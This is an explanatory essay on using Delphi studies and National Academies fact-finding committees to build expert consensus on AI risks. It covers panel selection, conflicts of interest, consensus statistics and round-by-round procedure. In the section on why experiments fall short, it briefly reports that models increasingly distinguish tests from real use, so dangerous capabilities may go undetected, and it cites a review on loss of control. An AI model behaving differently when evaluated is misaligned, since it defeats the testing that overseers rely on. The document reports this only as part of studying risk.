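# Delphi studies and fact-finding committees as ways to establish expert consensus on AI risks

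## Two ways of asking experts about risks that cannot yet be measured

Delphi studies and fact-finding committees are structured ways to use expert judgment when measurements are missing. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers questions anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds the experts receive a summary of the group's answers and reasons. A fact-finding committee is a small group of named members who gather evidence, deliberate in private and sign a joint report. Governments and researchers have used both to judge the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

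A typical question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts a version of this question in late 2025. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to rights or democracy. The panel gave an average probability of 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the risk it ranked as most severe, assuming nobody adds new AI-specific protections. Such figures depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with stricter thresholds, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

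Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and records of smaller AI incidents are a poor substitute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, to show how harms from January 2020 to August 2026 divide among rights, physical safety and economic assets. Those records cover only incidents that the media reported, and they do not measure how often small harms grow into large ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that incident records often lack detail on what the AI system did, and that public lists of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's role even where other sources confirm it.

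Engineers in older industries found a way to estimate the risk of disasters without past cases to draw on. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke the catastrophic failure of a nuclear plant into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. The method requires a fairly complete list of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can draw up such a list for AI systems that perform many kinds of task in open-ended settings.

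Experiments fall short for a different reason. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can show that a model can write working attack code, but harm also requires a person who wants to use the code, a target, and defences that fail, and the benchmark covers none of these. The tests have also become less dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before release. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of tests bearing on whether people could lose control of AI systems, rates the evidence as weak. It attributes this to the immaturity of the tests and expressly declines to conclude that the risk is low.

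Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. One response is expert elicitation, the use of structured procedures to collect experts' judgments, but it does not replace the missing evidence. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts depend on the same test results and incident reports, and struggle to give informed estimates without them.

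### The Delphi study, the consensus study and the expert interview

The Delphi study comes from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, a RAND report of November 1951 described how seven experts estimated the number of atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs; after further questionnaires, the range narrowed to 167 to 360. The report stayed secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then published an account of the experiment in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, which stated its aim as "the most reliable opinion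 consensus of a group of experts".

Norman Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969) later set out the three features that still define the method and matched each to a fault of face-to-face discussion. Anonymity weakens the influence of the person who talks most, who sways the group but is seldom the best informed. Controlled feedback, in which the organisers choose what summary to send back to members, cuts out talk that serves personal or group interests rather than the problem. A statistical group answer, such as the median of the final estimates, takes every member's view into account without forcing anyone to agree.

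The best-known fact-finding committees are those of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government under an 1863 charter from Congress. These committees mainly produce consensus studies. The National Academies' *Our Study Process* describes how staff and the sponsor first agree on a written statement of task, which sets the questions the committee must answer. The Academies then publish the names of the proposed members for comment. Members serve without pay and as individuals, so a scientist from a company or a campaign group does not speak for it. They collect evidence largely in public, deliberate in private, answer outside reviewers' comments and sign off on one report. The sponsor has no opportunity to suggest changes. The finished report also "represents the position of the National Academies", in the standard wording used,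 for instance, in *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017).

"Fact-finding" here means gathering evidence through hearings, submissions and reading. In law and diplomacy it often means investigating who did what, but a committee on AI risks has a different job because most of the events it considers have not happened.

In an expert interview, a researcher talks with one expert, who does not see other experts' answers. Interviews have no fixed format. The researcher may ask which paths to disaster the expert takes seriously, or may ask for a number. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of asking how likely one step of a harmful scenario is, given an AI capability that testers have measured. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends elicitation for qualitative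 questions too, such as where a problem's boundaries lie and which assumptions a model should make. Interviews suit these questions because the researcher can ask what the expert meant. They can stand alone, help organisers write a Delphi questionnaire, or provide evidence for a committee.

### Knowledge, opinion and speculation

Dalkey sorted experts' statements by the evidence behind them. He called a statement "knowledge" if a great deal of evidence confirmed it, "speculation" if little or none did, and "opinion" if there was some basis for believing it but too little confirmation to call it knowledge. An opinion has a middling chance of being true, so anyone who uses it must accept a reasonable probability that it is false. Dalkey wanted to stop analysts from dismissing everything short of knowledge as speculation. He admitted that the borders between the categories were fuzzy and that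 there was no objective way to measure where a statement belonged.

The question about 2030 involves knowledge, opinion and speculation. A model's score on a particular test is knowledge. The claim that a model with this score would help a novice carry out a cyberattack is opinion, with some evidence from tests and incidents. The probability of a catastrophe over several years also depends on systems that nobody has built yet and on how governments will react, and much of that is speculation. A Delphi panel can still estimate this probability, although Dalkey found it hard to say how much refined speculation helps a decision-maker. The National Academies are stricter and, under their current principles, refuse projects "for which an evidence base is insufficient".

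A separate distinction is between factual judgments and value judgments. A factual judgment is about what is or will be true, so events can in principle prove it right or wrong. A value judgment is about what matters or what someone ought to do. Saeri and colleagues asked who is exposed to a given AI risk, which is largely a factual question that better data could settle. They also asked who should bear responsibility for the risk, which is largely a value judgment, so two experts with identical data may still disagree. Dalkey tested his method on factual questions only. He reported some evidence that people who state personal values change their answers very little when they see the group's.

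A question that looks factual can also involve value judgments. Putting a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses and the collapse of democracy on the same level of a scale implies that they are comparably bad. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that an irreversible authoritarian takeover might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The National Academies say they avoid projects that would require value judgments. A sponsor who wants one of their committees to rank the risks of AI would therefore have to separate the question of what could happen from that of what would be worst.

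### Reading a panel's numbers

Suppose that seven experts put the probability of some event at 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40%. The median is the middle answer, 10%. The quartiles cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, here at 2% and 20%. The distance between them, 18 percentage points, is the interquartile range, a common measure of how closely a panel agrees. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) describes how organisers of early Delphi studies invited respondents outside the middle half to defend or reconsider their answers. In this example, those would be the experts who answered 1% and 40%.

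The mean, or ordinary average, of these seven answers is about 13%. If the most worried expert moved from 40% to 90%, the mean would rise to about 20% while the median stayed at 10%. The 21.5% above is also a mean, so a minority with very high estimates could have lifted it well above what the typical panel member believes.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance occurs. Nobody can check this from a single forecast, because whether a catastrophe happens by 2030 would neither confirm nor refute a 10% estimate. Evidence about calibration therefore has to come from many other forecasts. For this reason, Saeri and colleagues describe their averages as a summary of what experts believe and warn against treating them as calibrated frequencies.

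### Three meanings of consensus

Reports on expert judgment use the word "consensus" for three different things. One is numerical consensus, which means that the answers lie close together. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. They set no such rule for the probabilities of harm. There, the experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the 21.5% is an average of widely differing answers.

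Signed consensus means that every member of a group accepts a text. Members can agree on wording even when they disagree on numbers. For example, committee members with private estimates of 1% and 30% can both sign a statement that current evidence does not support a reliable estimate. Their signatures are still meaningful because each member answers for the text by name and, at the National Academies, has the right to publish a dissent. Contributing to a report does not imply the same agreement. More than 100 experts helped produce the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair.

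Field-wide consensus means that the great majority of researchers in a subject accept a claim, as climate scientists accept that burning fossil fuels warms the planet. The National Academies use the word in this sense when they write of "established scientific consensus". A Delphi panel or a committee cannot create this consensus, and can show that it exists only to the extent that its members represent the field. On AI risks, Jackson and colleagues find no consensus even on the best current way to model them.

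### Why agreement is not accuracy

Dalkey showed that the median of a panel's answers is always at least as close to the true value as half of the answers are. If the true value is below the median, every answer above the median is farther away, and the reverse holds if the true value is above it. But this only compares the median with the panel's own answers. If all the members rely on the same misleading test result, the median will be wrong too. Dalkey noted that a group has at least as much information as any one member, but also at least as much misinformation.

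Experts can also come to agree without any new evidence. One cause is anchoring, in which a number that people see before giving an estimate pulls their estimate towards it. An expert who has just read "some put the risk at 20%" will tend to answer higher than one who has read "some put it at 1%". Another cause is conformity pressure, which pulls people towards the view of a majority or a high-status person for reasons other than evidence. For example, an expert who believes the risk is 2% might say 10% because a famous colleague has said 15%. Anonymity in a Delphi study prevents experts from knowing which answer came from the famous colleague, but they can still feel pressure to conform to the majority because the feedback shows them where the group stands. The group's median may also act as an anchor.

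In RAND's 1968 experiments, Dalkey tested whether agreement indicates accuracy. University students estimated figures of the kind found in an almanac, and he compared the spread of their answers with their error. The correlation was weak, at 0.26. Error did rise steadily with spread when he averaged over many questions, so a wide spread is a fair warning sign, but a narrow spread on any single question is little evidence of accuracy. The seven experts of 1951 began with answers that differed by a factor of a hundred and ended within a factor of about two, but no event has ever shown whether the true number lay in their final range of 167 to 360.

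## Choosing the experts

Panel members can share an error before anyone asks them a question, because whoever selects them also determines what the people on the panel know, whom they trust and what they stand to gain. Delphi organisers have almost complete freedom in selecting members. The National Academies must follow a federal statute and their own detailed policy when they select committee members, but critics still dispute their choices.

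### Filling a Delphi panel

The organisers of a Delphi study set their own criteria for joining the panel. They may require publications on the subject, a number of years in a relevant job, or a post at a regulator or company. The choice of criteria matters a great deal for AI risks, because the people who could claim to be experts know very different things. An engineer who trains models knows what they can do, while a virologist knows what else an attacker would need to make a biological weapon. Requiring papers on AI safety would exclude most virologists and admit many people who entered that field because they already thought the danger was serious.

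Some evidence suggests that panels do better when their expertise matches the question. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, a review of research on the Delphi method by Rowe and Wright, describes a 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow with one panel of computing company staff and another of naval personnel. Over successive rounds, the panels' estimates became more accurate on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. Rowe and Wright call this evidence slight. They also report that expert opinion is more useful for assessing the present than for predicting change. An expert on what today's models can do may therefore have no special skill at forecasting what models will do in 2030. This is one reason to consider adding superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

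Once organisers have criteria, they can invite people from a list, such as researchers who have recently published papers. They can also ask participants to refer others, which helps them find people who are not on any list, such as company staff who do not publish. But people tend to recommend colleagues, who often think alike. Organisers can also let experts nominate themselves through an open call, which reaches the most people but gives organisers the least control over who takes part.

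All these routes depend on people agreeing to take part, and those who worry about a risk have more reason to spend several hours on a questionnaire about it. Suppose half of a field puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the other half at 20%, and the worried half is twice as likely to accept an invitation. Two-thirds of the panel will then come from the worried half. The panel's mean will be 14%, compared with 11% for the whole field, and its median will be 20%. Inviting ten times as many people in the same way would not remove this bias. The bias could run in the other direction, for example if the most alarmed researchers thought surveys were a waste of time.

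Organisers can at least show whether self-selection has skewed a panel. They can publish how many people they invited by each route and how many accepted, and compare the answers of invited experts with those of volunteers. They can also ask everyone who declines a single question about the level of risk. If the people who declined give much lower answers than the panel, readers should not treat the panel's median as the view of the field.

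### Filling a National Academies committee

The Academies begin with a wide search. In 2022 they received more than 350 nominations for a committee on misinformation about science and appointed 14 people, according to Social Science Space's *NAS Announces Committee Studying Misinformation on Science* (2022). Sponsors, interest groups and members of the public may suggest names, but the institution alone makes the final choice under the National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003). *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin, 2006) reports that, in practice, staff draw up a list and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves it.

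Under the National Academies' current *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025), staff must consider whether the committee members together cover the disciplines the task requires and bring an appropriate range of perspectives. Staff also weigh age, region, type of employer, and the value of including elected members of the Academies. People with strong views may serve only if they remain open to evidence that could change their minds, and the Academies may then need to add someone with contrasting views.

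The appointments are provisional. The Academies post the names with short biographies and give the public 20 calendar days to comment, according to their page *Provide Comments on a Project*. Each nominee also fills in a confidential disclosure form, and the members discuss one another's biases and interests in a closed session at their first meeting. A committee's membership can change at this stage. For example, after public comments and two resignations, the Academies added a molecular biologist and two sociologists with international experience to their committee on genetically engineered crops. That brought it to 20 members, which is large for the Academies.

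Section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act is the legal basis for much of this procedure. In January 1997, in a case brought by animal rights groups, a federal appeals court ruled that the original 1972 act, which governs committees that advise federal agencies, also covered the Academies. The Academies protested that government control would destroy their independence, and that December Congress wrote a separate section for them. It is now in the U.S. Code under the title *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*.

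Under Section 15, an agency may not use advice from an Academies committee that it commissioned if any agency or federal officer actually managed or controlled the committee. The Academies must also have published the members' names and biographies and allowed public comment. They must have made their "best efforts" to ensure that nobody with a relevant conflict of interest served, unless they promptly disclosed the conflict and found it unavoidable; that the membership was "fairly balanced as determined by the Academy"; and that the report reflected the Academies' independent judgment.

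The wording lets the Academies decide what balance means. Goozner and Maudlin point out that Section 15 omits a phrase about balancing "points of view" that applies to the government's own advisory committees. The section also covers only work done under an agreement with a federal agency, so it would not apply if a foundation paid for a study of AI risks, although the Academies' own policy still would.

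Committees have selection biases of their own. The search favours people the Academies' staff and members already know, and Goozner and Maudlin urged the institution to stop relying on "existing boards, committees and routine contacts". Elected membership of an Academy also counts in a candidate's favour, and most people earn it for work done years earlier. In a field as young as AI safety, this probably favours senior computer scientists over the people who run today's tests. The work is unpaid and often lasts a year or more, so it is easier for a tenured professor to take on than for an engineer at a start-up. Finally, under the policy, members should be able to "work together to reach scientific consensus". This is reasonable, but it may exclude an awkward dissenter who would have spotted a mistake the other members shared.

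### Points of view and conflicts of interest

The Academies distinguish bias from conflict of interest. According to their 2003 policy, which still gives the fullest explanation, bias usually comes from intellectual conviction or close association with a group. It does not normally disqualify anyone, because other committee members can balance it. A conflict of interest is an interest, usually financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. The Academies exclude people with such an interest, whether or not they are actually biased, to avoid giving outsiders a reasonable ground for dismissing the report.

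Whether an interest counts as a conflict depends on the question the committee must answer. Under the 2003 policy, for example, a consultant to an aerospace company could join a broad study of future space missions despite the company's general interest in the subject. But in a study of proposed biotechnology rules, an employee of a company that the rules would affect has a conflict.

The 2025 policy turns these principles into tests. People have a conflict if they, their partner or a dependent child hold a financial interest that the outcome could affect "directly and predictably". Assets worth less than $15,000 do not count, nor do diversified funds. Current employment by an affected organisation, or paid consulting for one, is also a conflict, whatever the pay. Research money is not, provided that the funder awarded it on merit and placed no restrictions on the work or its publication.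 The Academies can make an exception only if they cannot find another available person with the same expertise and no conflict, and they must then disclose the conflict on their website and in the report.

Past ties do not disqualify anyone, but members must disclose relevant relationships from the previous five years, along with publications and public statements in which they took a position on a central issue. Employees of the sponsor may serve only if they offer unique expertise and have no part in the sponsor's decisions on the subject.

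### Disputes over who sat on committees

Critics have long argued that these rules let in too many people with ties to industry. Goozner and Maudlin examined 320 members of 21 committees in a 2006 study for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health advocacy group. They found that 56 members, or 18%, had financial ties in the previous five years to companies or industry groups with a stake in the outcome. By their count, 66 members leaned towards industry and nine towards environmental or public-interest groups. On a panel that evaluated a federal programme for storing carbon dioxide, ten of the 11 members had ties to the petroleum, energy or chemical industries.

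These figures do not describe Academies committees in general, because Goozner and Maudlin did not choose the 21 committees at random, and most dealt with health or environmental regulation, where industry has most at stake. They also counted ties that had ended. For example, they objected to a member of a seafood committee who had recently completed an industry-funded study of the same topic. The Academies' executive director replied that the member had finished the work before being appointed. Goozner and Maudlin did not try to judge whether the committees' reports were wrong.

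A similar dispute followed the Academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops, which found no evidence that the crops had caused health or environmental problems. The report stated that the committee had identified no conflicts of interest among its members. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, searched patents, published papers and CVs and found financial conflicts for six of the 20 members. Five had received company research funding and five held patents or patent applications on genetically engineered crops. All the interests favoured genetic engineering. Krimsky and Schwab looked back to 2012, two years before the study began, and set no minimum value for investments, so their test was stricter than the Academies'. But they argued that five of the six had current interests that appeared to meet the Academies' own definition. Schwab worked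 for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group.

The National Academies (2017) answered that every member had complied with their policy and called it "unfair and disingenuous" to apply a different one. Weeks later, they announced a review of that policy. They also began to name members with recognised conflicts of interest in the reports, not only on their website, and extended the disclosure rules to staff. The Chronicle of Higher Education described the changes as a response to complaints about this report and an earlier one on pain relief. The crops committee rejected that account in a letter to the editor, which the Genetic Literacy Project reposted.

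According to the Chronicle, the Academies had recognised a relevant conflict for 14 of some 5,500 experts in the previous year, or about 0.3%. The critics' figures were 18% and 30%. The critics had picked contentious committees, but much of the gap comes from differences in what each side counts as a conflict, so a sponsor comparing such figures should check the definitions first.

The third complaint concerned a February 2021 report on drug companies that sell medicines in oversized vials, which makes patients pay for doses that go to waste. The committee advised Congress not to make the companies repay the money. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that at least seven of the 14 members had current or past ties to drug companies, and that the report did not mention these ties. One was a paid expert witness for the drug maker Merck at the time. The Academies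 had disclosed "unavoidable" conflicts for two other members, so at least nine of the 14 had ties to the industry.

In September 2021 the Academies adopted a new policy that requires them to disclose members' relevant relationships from the past five years. POGO wanted them to exclude people with such relationships, and to look back ten years. It also objected that a member could own just under $15,000 of shares in each of any number of affected companies, and that the exemption for merit-based research money left a large gap. The January 2025 version keeps the five-year limit, the exemption and the $15,000 threshold, which is higher than the $10,000 threshold that Krimsky and Schwab had wanted to abolish.

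Industry complains too. In its *Formaldehyde Panel Extension Request to NASEM*, the American Chemistry Council objected that some posted biographies were inaccurate and that the public needed to know more about members' conflicts of interest. It also alleged that the Environmental Protection Agency had helped choose the members, which would matter legally because of the ban on agency control. POGO made much the same complaint about the biographies from the other side. The 20 days of public comment are of little use if the biographies leave out the relevant ties.

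None of these cases shows that a tie changed a committee's conclusions. Krimsky and Schwab cite research in several fields showing that company-funded studies tend to favor the company. But that evidence concerns individual studies, and a committee report has many authors and outside reviewers. The damage to trust is easier to see, because readers who learn about a tie from a critic rather than from the report have reason to wonder what else the report omitted.

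In 2026 a dispute over authors threatened the Academies' funding. It concerned a climate science chapter in a reference manual for judges, which is not a consensus study. Republican officials accused the chapter's two authors of favouring lawsuits against oil companies, and President Trump ordered officials to look at the Academies' federal grants and contracts. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that in August the Academies took the chapter off their website and announced a review of how they had produced it. They stressed that the review did not concern the validity of climate science. According to *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual* (Mogensen), the authors replied that scientists and judges had reviewed the chapter and that it had met the same standards as the rest of the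 manual.

According to *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026), a critical account of the affair, emails that a congressional committee released in September show that the Academies first invited a lawyer whose firm represents cities and counties in such lawsuits. He recommended two co-authors. The committee overseeing the manual then decided that he should not be an author because of his litigation work, but it kept the two people he had recommended, and he continued to contribute informally to the draft. If this account is right, removing him as an author did little to reduce the effect of his conflict of interest.

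### Experts who work for AI developers

The choice between knowledge and independence is unusually hard in AI. Much of what anyone knows about the most capable models comes from the companies that build them, which can study unreleased systems and internal test results that outsiders rarely see. But their staff have salaries, and often shares, that depend on how governments respond to the risks. This could bias their answers in either direction. An employee may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate what the models can do to impress investors.

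Under the Academies' policy, whether someone could serve would depend on the committee's statement of task. A developer's employee could probably join a committee on research priorities in AI safety, since its advice would not directly and predictably affect the company's finances. The same person would almost certainly have a conflict of interest on a committee asked whether the government should license large models. An engineer who had left the company a month earlier and sold all her shares could serve on either committee and would only have to disclose the job. If she had kept $20,000 in shares, she would be treated like the employee. University researchers with company grants would often qualify, because the policy exempts merit-based funding.

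The policy is less strict for people on the other side of the debate. An employee of a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development must disclose the job, but the group normally has no financial interest in the outcome, so the policy treats the link as a matter of viewpoint. A committee could therefore include a dedicated campaigner who was open to persuasion but exclude a company scientist with no firm opinion. The Academies can correct for this only when they judge whether a committee's membership is balanced.

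A committee can also hear evidence from company staff without appointing them, by inviting them to speak at a public session. The staff then have no vote on the conclusions. One weakness POGO notes is that these speakers do not have to disclose their interests.

Delphi organisers can admit company staff, and anonymity may let staff give estimates that their employers would dislike. But anonymity also hides participants' interests from readers, because nobody outside the study can check who gave which answer. By contrast, anyone can look up the 14 members of the drug-pricing committee, as POGO did. Delphi organisers should ask every participant about employment, shares and funding, and publish separate results for people with and without ties to developers. If the two groups give similar estimates, the ties matter less. If the estimates differ, readers still cannot tell whether the cause is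 self-interest or inside knowledge, but they know that the overall median depends on how many company staff the organisers recruited.

### How many experts a panel needs

Averaging improves estimates because individual errors partly cancel out, but errors that experts share do not. Let each expert's error have variance s², a measure of its typical size, and let the errors of any two experts have correlation r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. The average error of n experts is the sum of their errors divided by n. Its variance contains n terms of size s², one for each expert, and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair, all divided by n². This simplifies to

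s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. The table gives the variance of the average as a multiple of s².

| Number of experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.280 | 0.440 | 0.600 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.358 | 0.542 |
| 20 | 0.145 | 0.335 | 0.525 |
| 272 | 0.103 | 0.303 | 0.502 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 12 experts to 272, the size of Saeri and colleagues' panel, reduces the variance of the average estimate from 0.358s² to 0.303s², where s² is the variance of one expert's error. The typical error falls by only about 8%, because it depends on the square root of the variance. Twelve experts would be as accurate as the 272 if their errors had a correlation of 0.24. An organiser with limited time should therefore look for people who rely on different evidence and methods before looking for more people.

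Making a panel more varied can make its average less accurate if the new members know less. Suppose a more mixed panel of 12 lowers the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 but raises s² by half. The variance of its average is then 0.4 times the original s², which is worse than before. The formula also leaves out any bias shared by the whole panel, such as the excess of worried volunteers described above, which a larger panel would not remove. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, because measuring the real one would require many questions with known answers, which do not exist for AI catastrophes.

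Rowe and Wright draw similar advice from the research literature, recommending between five and 20 experts with varied knowledge of the subject. One of the experiments they review compared Delphi groups of five, seven, nine and 11 people, and another compared groups of three, seven and 11. Neither found clear differences in accuracy. The experiments were small and could easily have missed a modest gain from larger groups. They also did not test panels of hundreds, so the upper limit of 20 is based more on cost and on models of averaging than on direct evidence. Academies committees are usually within this range. For example, a call for nominations in the National Law Review sought about 16 people for a study of environmental challenges, from fields as varied as exposure science, informatics and risk communication.

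Large panels are instead useful for finding out what a field believes. If half of all experts in a field hold some view, a random sample of 12 will typically miss the true share by about 14 percentage points, and a sample of 272 by about three. With a large panel, researchers can also compare company staff with academics, or virologists with computer scientists. But these error figures apply only to random samples, not to panels of volunteers and their acquaintances.

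## Running a Delphi study, round by round

After recruiting a panel, organisers must still choose among many versions of the Delphi method. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 Delphi studies and found that the researchers in 43% of them described their procedure as modified. Because procedures vary this much, a sponsor should ask for a written protocol before the first round. It should specify where the questions come from, what feedback the experts will see, what counts as consensus and when the polling will stop.

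Two recent checklists can help with the protocol. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, list 35 things that researchers should report about any formal consensus exercise in health research. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, present DELPHISTAR, a list of 38 items for Delphi studies in those fields. Both lists cover reporting rather than conduct, but organisers should read them before starting, because the definition of consensus must be settled before the results are in. Neither list has an item on whether an expert's probabilities are consistent with one another, so a study that forecasts AI risks needs additional items. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* cautions that it is too early to know how widely researchers will adopt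 the two checklists. Both teams used a Delphi study to choose their items, and their published records show how the method works in practice.

### An open or a structured first round

In the classic procedure, as Rowe and Wright describe it, the organisers begin with an open round. They ask experts which issues matter, merge the answers into one list and build the next questionnaire from it. A study of AI risks might begin by asking how AI could cause more than a million deaths by 2030. Experts may name a route to disaster that the organisers overlooked. But an open round takes extra time and produces a lot of text, and the organisers may drop or reshape ideas when they sort it. In 62% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the researchers did not report how they analysed open answers.

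Most organisers skip the open round and start with a finished questionnaire, based on published research or interviews. This saves a round and yields independent estimates on every question before anyone has seen feedback. However, the experts may have to answer questions they consider incomplete or irrelevant. Rowe and Wright found little research on whether an open round is worth the effort, because experiments on the Delphi method almost always omit it.

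Gattrell and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their panel voted on 41 draft items in the first round and could propose others, and the organisers added seven new items to the second round. This design would suit a sponsor who has a list of AI risks but doubts it is complete. A fully open round is probably worth the extra work if experts dispute which risks exist at all, but probably not if the sponsor needs a probability for one defined event.

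### Wording, scales and the pilot

Small changes in wording can produce very different answers. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said so when the question specified that radicals could hold meetings and express their views. The longer question was clearer about what freedom of speech involves, although the word "radicals" may also have put people off. "AI catastrophe" is similarly vague, because one expert may think of a million deaths and another of human extinction. A usable question states the outcome, the threshold, the deadline and any assumptions about new regulation.

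Long questions have drawbacks too. Schifano and Niederberger cite a recommendation from futures research to keep each item under about 25 words. They also report an experiment in which longer and more abstract statements led to more moderate answers. Organisers can put the full definition at the top of the page and keep the questions below it short.

Harold Sackman, a RAND researcher, thought that no single sentence could define a complex future event. In *Delphi Critique* (1975), he compared Delphi questions to inkblots in which each expert sees a different scenario, and suggested that one complex item may need its own questionnaire. For AI risks, this could mean asking about each step of a single attack rather than asking one question about each of 30 risks. Rowe and Wright say that researchers have not settled whether breaking a probability into steps improves estimates.

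Rowe and Wright recommend asking for answers as frequencies where possible. In one experiment they describe, students were overconfident about individual answers but accurately estimated how many they had got right in total. An organiser could therefore ask how many of 100 companies using an AI agent will suffer a serious security breach within a year. A global catastrophe doesn't belong to a group of similar cases, so experts have to give a probability. Odds are a poor substitute because people tend to give more extreme answers as odds. The answer box should accept decimals, or an expert who believes the risk is 0.1% will have to enter 0% or 1%.

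Experts can also give a low, a middle and a high estimate. Dalkey found that his students had no difficulty with this. But people who state a middle figure first tend to stay too close to it, which makes their ranges too narrow. It therefore seems safer to ask for the low and high figures first. Organisers can also check whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. According to Rowe and Wright, the total exceeds 100% more often as the number of outcomes grows. They advise organisers to show experts such inconsistencies and let the experts correct them.

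Question order can also affect answers, and Schifano and Niederberger cite advice to randomise it. Organisers should then test the questionnaire on a few people outside the panel, time them and ask what they took each question to mean. In the DELPHISTAR study, colleagues who had not worked on the questionnaire tested it before every round, which is sensible because new wording can introduce mistakes. Under ACCORD, researchers should describe their pilot or state that they had none, but the DELPHISTAR panel rejected a similar item.

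### What to send back between rounds

The simplest feedback is statistical, usually the median and quartiles of the previous round's estimates. Organisers can also send rationales, the experts' written reasons for their estimates. Classic Delphi studies ask for reasons only from experts whose estimates fall outside the middle half, but Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting them from everyone, because people can reach the same number for different reasons. Suppose two experts both put the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack at 5%. One thinks current models give poor laboratory advice, and the other thinks few people would attempt an attack. If a new model gives much better advice, only the first expert has a clear reason to revise the estimate.

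Rowe and Wright tested whether seeing other members' reasons improves forecasts in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996). Some participants saw averages of the group's estimates, some saw other members' reasons but no averages, and some answered again with no feedback. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They were less inclined than the others to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the correct answer. Participants in the other two conditions made larger changes, but these did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

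Dalkey's earlier test had pointed the other way. One group of students wrote reasons for answers outside the middle half of responses and received a summary of those reasons, while a control group received only statistics. The first group's estimates improved no more than the control group's. Dalkey noted that the students had only opinions to exchange, not hard information. A panel on AI risks might have more to gain, since a virologist and a software engineer know different facts. Collecting reasons is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee better estimates.

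Repetition alone did not help in Dalkey's experiments. When students answered 20 questions again without feedback, the group median improved on nine and worsened on nine. In a second test, it improved on four and worsened on seven. But Rowe and Wright cite two later studies in which groups without feedback did at least as well as Delphi groups. Most of those Delphi groups saw only simple statistics, so feedback limited to averages seems to add little.

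Organisers can also show experts their own previous answers. In one experiment that Schifano and Niederberger describe, this made experts less likely to change their answers but had no detectable effect on the final consensus. Another option is to show separate results for each type of expert, such as AI company staff and academics. Two trials in health research had conflicting results on whether this brings the groups closer together. If only two company employees take part, a separate summary could reveal their answers to each other and to anyone who knows they are on the panel.

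Organisers often reword unclear questions between rounds, and they should mark every change. Gattrell and colleagues treated an item as new if its meaning had changed. This is a good rule for questions about probabilities too, because a lower estimate after a rewording may only mean that the new wording defines the event more narrowly.

### A worked example

Suppose nine experts estimate the probability that a defined AI disaster will happen by 2030. They then see the median and quartiles of the estimates, along with one another's reasons, and answer again.

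| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Round 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 25 | 60 |

The median is 10% in both rounds, while the mean falls from 17.6% to 15.9%. If we take the third and seventh answers as the quartiles, the interquartile range falls from 15 percentage points to 10.

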